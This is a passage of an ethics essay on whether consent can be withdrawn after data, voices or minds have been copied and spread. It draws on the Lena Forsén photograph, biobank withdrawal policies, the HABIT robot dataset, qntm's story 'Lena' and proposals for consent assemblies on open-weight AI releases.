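In the 1970s, engineers scanned part of a *Playboy* photograph of Lena Forsén, a Swedish model, and researchers used it for decades to test image-processing software. In a 2019 documentary, she said it was time for her to retire from technology. Since April 2024, the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional association, has refused new papers that include the picture. It is still online and in old papers, but her request and other people's objections changed what researchers consider acceptable.

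This kind of withdrawal has limits. A holder who never hears about it will carry on in good faith. Sun separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person deserves blame for it, and such a holder may be using the voice without permission but deserve no blame. A scammer who hears about it won't care. So the premise is false if it means that Renata hasn't withdrawn consent, but close to true if it means that withdrawing won't protect her from the people she fears most.

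France's Intellectual Property Code lets an author who has transferred publishing rights withdraw the work even after publication, but the author must compensate the publisher in advance for the loss. Readers keep the copies they have already bought. If the author later decides to publish the work, they must first offer it to the same publisher on the original terms, which discourages authors from withdrawing just to get a better deal.

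If Renata had such a right and her publisher stood to lose €40,000 by stopping, she would have to pay the publisher that amount first. The publisher would be no worse off, but an actor who sold her voice because she needed €1,000 could not afford to use the right. Renata could not rely on it anyway, because French law gives it to authors and not to performers. A developer who regretted publishing a program could not use it either, unless their contract allowed it, because the law excludes software. Legislators evidently thought that people who depend on a program need more certainty than a publisher of novels does.

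### How much control withdrawal needs

The third premise is true if it means that nobody can stop every use of every copy. But withdrawal rarely has to go that far. A takedown can prevent most new downloads even if a mirror stays online, and customers with signed contracts are easier to stop than anonymous users.

The argument seems strong only if "stop" means ending much of the use in the second premise and ending all of it in the third. If withdrawal requires ending every use, people could hardly consent to anything that leaves a trace, including telling a friend a secret. If it requires ending only much of the use, people can often still withdraw after copies have spread.

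The weaker conclusion that people need to know more before they agree to a release nobody can undo still holds. Agreeing to one is like buying a sweater, which, as Sun points out, needs more thought when all sales are final than when the shop accepts returns. Before Renata signs, she should know that the company will hand out the file, that strangers can change it, and that withdrawing her consent will bind the company but may never reach the others who have copies.

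She should also consider how the release could limit her later choices, a problem Pistilli and Trevelin call the autonomy trap. For example, a free copy of her voice might compete with her for work and leave her less able to refuse a bad contract. No company can tell her everything strangers will do with it. If she understands this and still agrees, her consent is valid, but it is weaker evidence of what she would accept than consent to a particular audiobook.

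### What biobanks promise their donors

Medical researchers have already had to decide what withdrawing consent means after material has spread. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data from many people and supplies them to researchers for future studies, so donors cannot know all the uses in advance. Copies of their data may end up in laboratories around the world.

Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace how the right to withdraw grew and then shrank. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to experiments by Nazi doctors, let a person end an experiment if continuing seemed impossible to them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles, lets people withdraw at any time without reprisal. By the early 2000s, international guidelines said that donors could have their samples destroyed. In 2009, guidelines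 for studies of disease in populations let researchers decide whether to remove stored samples and data, as long as they told people at the start if they planned to keep them.

The right to withdraw from research originally protected people from what was being done to their bodies, and a researcher could honour it by stopping. Melham and colleagues argue that when the research uses a stored sample or a database record, withdrawal means forbidding future use. Nobody can reverse a finished analysis, and it may be impossible to separate one person's data from a published average.

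Other researchers disagree about how much a donor can demand. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of research on people's lifelong environmental exposures, cites one paper that supports participants' right to have their samples and related data destroyed at any point during a study. A second paper reports arguments that researchers cannot retrieve even coded samples, which someone with the key could trace to a donor, after sending them to collaborators on the other side of the world. A third says large international projects may deny the right to withdraw data because tracking the data is impractical.

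That last position is too convenient for the projects. It may be a good reason not to promise complete deletion, but a project that loses track of its data has partly chosen to, because it could have kept a list of recipients or let researchers analyse the data on its own servers.

Actual schemes vary a good deal. Melham and colleagues describe the terms of CARTaGENE in Canada and LifeGene in Sweden. *Exploring the Early-Life Microbiomes of Preterm Infants and Their Childhood Health Outcomes* describes the terms of BLOOM, a study of preterm babies. *Managing withdrawals and exclusions of study participants in COVID-19-research by NUKLEUS* describes a network of German COVID-19 studies that promises deletion, and *Experience and Operation of Establishing the Korea Biobank Network* describes the KNUH Biobank in South Korea, which also promises it.

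| Project | What withdrawal achieves | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| CARTaGENE | Researchers can no longer get the person's data and samples from the biobank | Current and completed studies keep what they have already used |
| LifeGene | The person chooses between no further contact, no further access and no further use | The biobank keeps some personal data, partly so that it doesn't contact the person again |
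| BLOOM | The study collects nothing new and, if the family asks, destroys data and samples that still identify the child | It cannot remove data that researchers have analysed, stripped of identifying details, published or linked |
| NUKLEUS | For complete withdrawal, the network deletes all the person's data from its systems and the study centre destroys the samples | Deletion from the network's systems does not undo published results |
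| KNUH Biobank | The biobank deletes the data and discards the samples | It also supplies researchers worldwide, whose copies it would have to trace |

CARTaGENE's terms in effect let donors withdraw only from future use, while NUKLEUS offers to erase data within its own systems. Consent under either can be valid, because donors who know the limits can decide whether to accept them. A form that promised deletion without mentioning collaborators' copies would be worse than either, since people might agree in the false belief that they could have every copy deleted.

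Donating to a biobank is only partly comparable to consenting to an open-weight release. Melham and colleagues argue that donors consent to "a regime of governance", meaning the committees and rules that decide who may use their samples. If a researcher proposes something offensive in 2035, someone can still refuse access. Researchers can also be identified, and they answer to employers and ethics committees. After a company publishes Renata's adapter, no committee decides who may use it, so she needs more warning than a biobank donor does.

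### The HABIT robot dataset

The people recorded for one recent dataset received much of that warning. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contains 164 hours of video of people working beside a robot. It was recorded so that robots could learn to hand things over, follow gestures and keep out of the way. The roughly ten employees in the videos signed a form explaining that the dataset would be posted on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone redistribute it.

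If a participant withdraws before publication, the team deletes every video that includes them, along with backups and working copies. After publication, it removes their recordings from its own pages within 14 business days and leaves them out of future versions and its own training. The consent form says that copies other people have already downloaded "cannot be recalled".

The participants therefore knew the most important fact before they agreed, and they had a period in which they could have withdrawn completely. A company publishing a voice model could offer an actor the same. For example, it could wait a month after the last recording session before releasing the model, and ask the actor again on the final day.

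It is harder to judge whether the participants were free to refuse, because they were full-time employees of the institution making the dataset. Song and colleagues guaranteed in writing that refusing or withdrawing would not affect anyone's job or performance review, and offered a contact outside the participant's management chain. These protections are sensible, but someone hired to collect such data might still hesitate to be the only person in a team of ten to say no.

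The team also reduced the potential harm to participants who later regret taking part. Participants had consented to fully identifiable video, but the team blurred their faces in the public version. A participant who leaves the company in five years will therefore be harder for strangers to recognise. The blurring made little difference to the videos' usefulness. When the researchers retrained a robot model on the blurred videos for six tasks, its success on each task changed by at most one trial in 20. Renata's company can't disguise her voice in her adapter in the same way, because its customers want that voice.

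### The copied man in "Lena"

The copies discussed so far have no wishes of their own. The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, takes its title from Forsén's photograph and is about copies of a mind. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain, taken from a researcher called Miguel Acevedo. Other people share the scan without his permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to control it. Acevedo comes to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. But people run huge numbers of copies as workers, because each one wakes up cooperative and hopeful, unaware of what has happened since the scan.

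Each running copy should decide for itself whether it will work. Its owner might say that it has already consented, because it remembers agreeing to the scan, but this defence fails whether or not the copy counts as the same person as Acevedo. If it does, it can change its mind as he could, and its present refusal overrides what it remembers agreeing to. If it does not, Acevedo never had the authority to consent to a life of work on its behalf.

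By the same reasoning, Acevedo can't withdraw consent on behalf of a running copy that wants to continue. He may hate that it exists and knows his secrets, and he could reasonably demand that it keep them. But deleting it would end the life of someone who objects. A stored scan that nobody is running has no present wishes, and Acevedo is the living person with the closest connection to it, so his withdrawal should be enough to forbid anyone from starting another copy.

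The hardest case is a copy that agrees. In the story, copies eventually rebel, and an owner can replace a rebellious copy with a fresh one that knows nothing about the rebellion. An owner can also keep restarting the scan and presenting the job differently until a copy says yes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one yes in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

An agreement obtained this way is very weak evidence of what the man would accept if he knew about the other 99 attempts. For its consent to be valid, the copy would at least need to know how long ago the scan happened, what earlier copies decided and what Acevedo now thinks. It would also need to be able to refuse without the owner starting again with a new copy. An owner who met those conditions would probably lose most of the scan's commercial value, which depends on its ignorance.

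### People whom nobody asked

Renata's consent can release people only from duties they owe to her. Suppose a scammer uses her published adapter to phone her mother and ask for money. Her mother never agreed to anything, and Renata had no power to agree for her. The same is true of people in the background of someone else's photograph, or patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the help of an open-weight model.

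A developer could not get consent from everyone a release might harm, and few people think it has to. A bus company doesn't ask each pedestrian before it runs a new route, but it has to follow safety rules, keep the risk reasonable and pay for the damage it causes. For the mother and the patients, the main question is whether the release was justified, and Renata's signature has almost no bearing on that. The permanence of the release matters a great deal, because the developer can't reverse a bad decision the way a bus company can cancel a route.

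*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups of ordinary people make some of these decisions in "consent assemblies". These are based on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a public question and recommend what to do. Organisers might invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 who together resemble the population. The members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the proposal, and accept it, reject it or set conditions. The assembly would issue a recommendation only with at least 75% agreement.

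In one case imagined by Kyi and colleagues, a start-up wants to buy people's uploaded pictures from several websites and train an image generator on them. The websites can't trace everyone affected, since some users have deleted their accounts and many photographs show people who never had one. A data protection authority therefore convenes a general assembly of users and non-users, and a separate assembly for women and racialised people. The general assembly refuses because people who uploaded pictures years earlier could not have foreseen this use. Kyi and colleagues wrote this outcome as part of a design exercise, so it illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

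An assembly would give people like Renata's mother a voice they otherwise lack, but its decision probably shouldn't count as consent. If 75 of 100 members approve, the other 25 have not given permission, and neither has anyone outside the assembly. A vote can give a regulator a good reason to allow a release, much as an election gives a government authority over people who voted against it. But it would still be unacceptable for a stranger to produce sexual images of a woman who objects.

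Kyi and colleagues recognise that group decisions can erode individual choice, and suggest letting people opt out. Opting out would work for a company that knows whose data it holds. But in the paper's example, the websites turned to an assembly because they couldn't identify everyone, and someone who wanted to opt out would first have to find their pictures.

They also recommend calling a new assembly when technology or the law changes. A second assembly could have a hosted model switched off, but it would have no more power over downloaded weights than Renata has over her adapter. An assembly considering open weights should therefore require stronger evidence, and perhaps a larger majority, than one considering a service the developer can shut down. It could also approve a hosted version for a year and then decide whether to release the weights.
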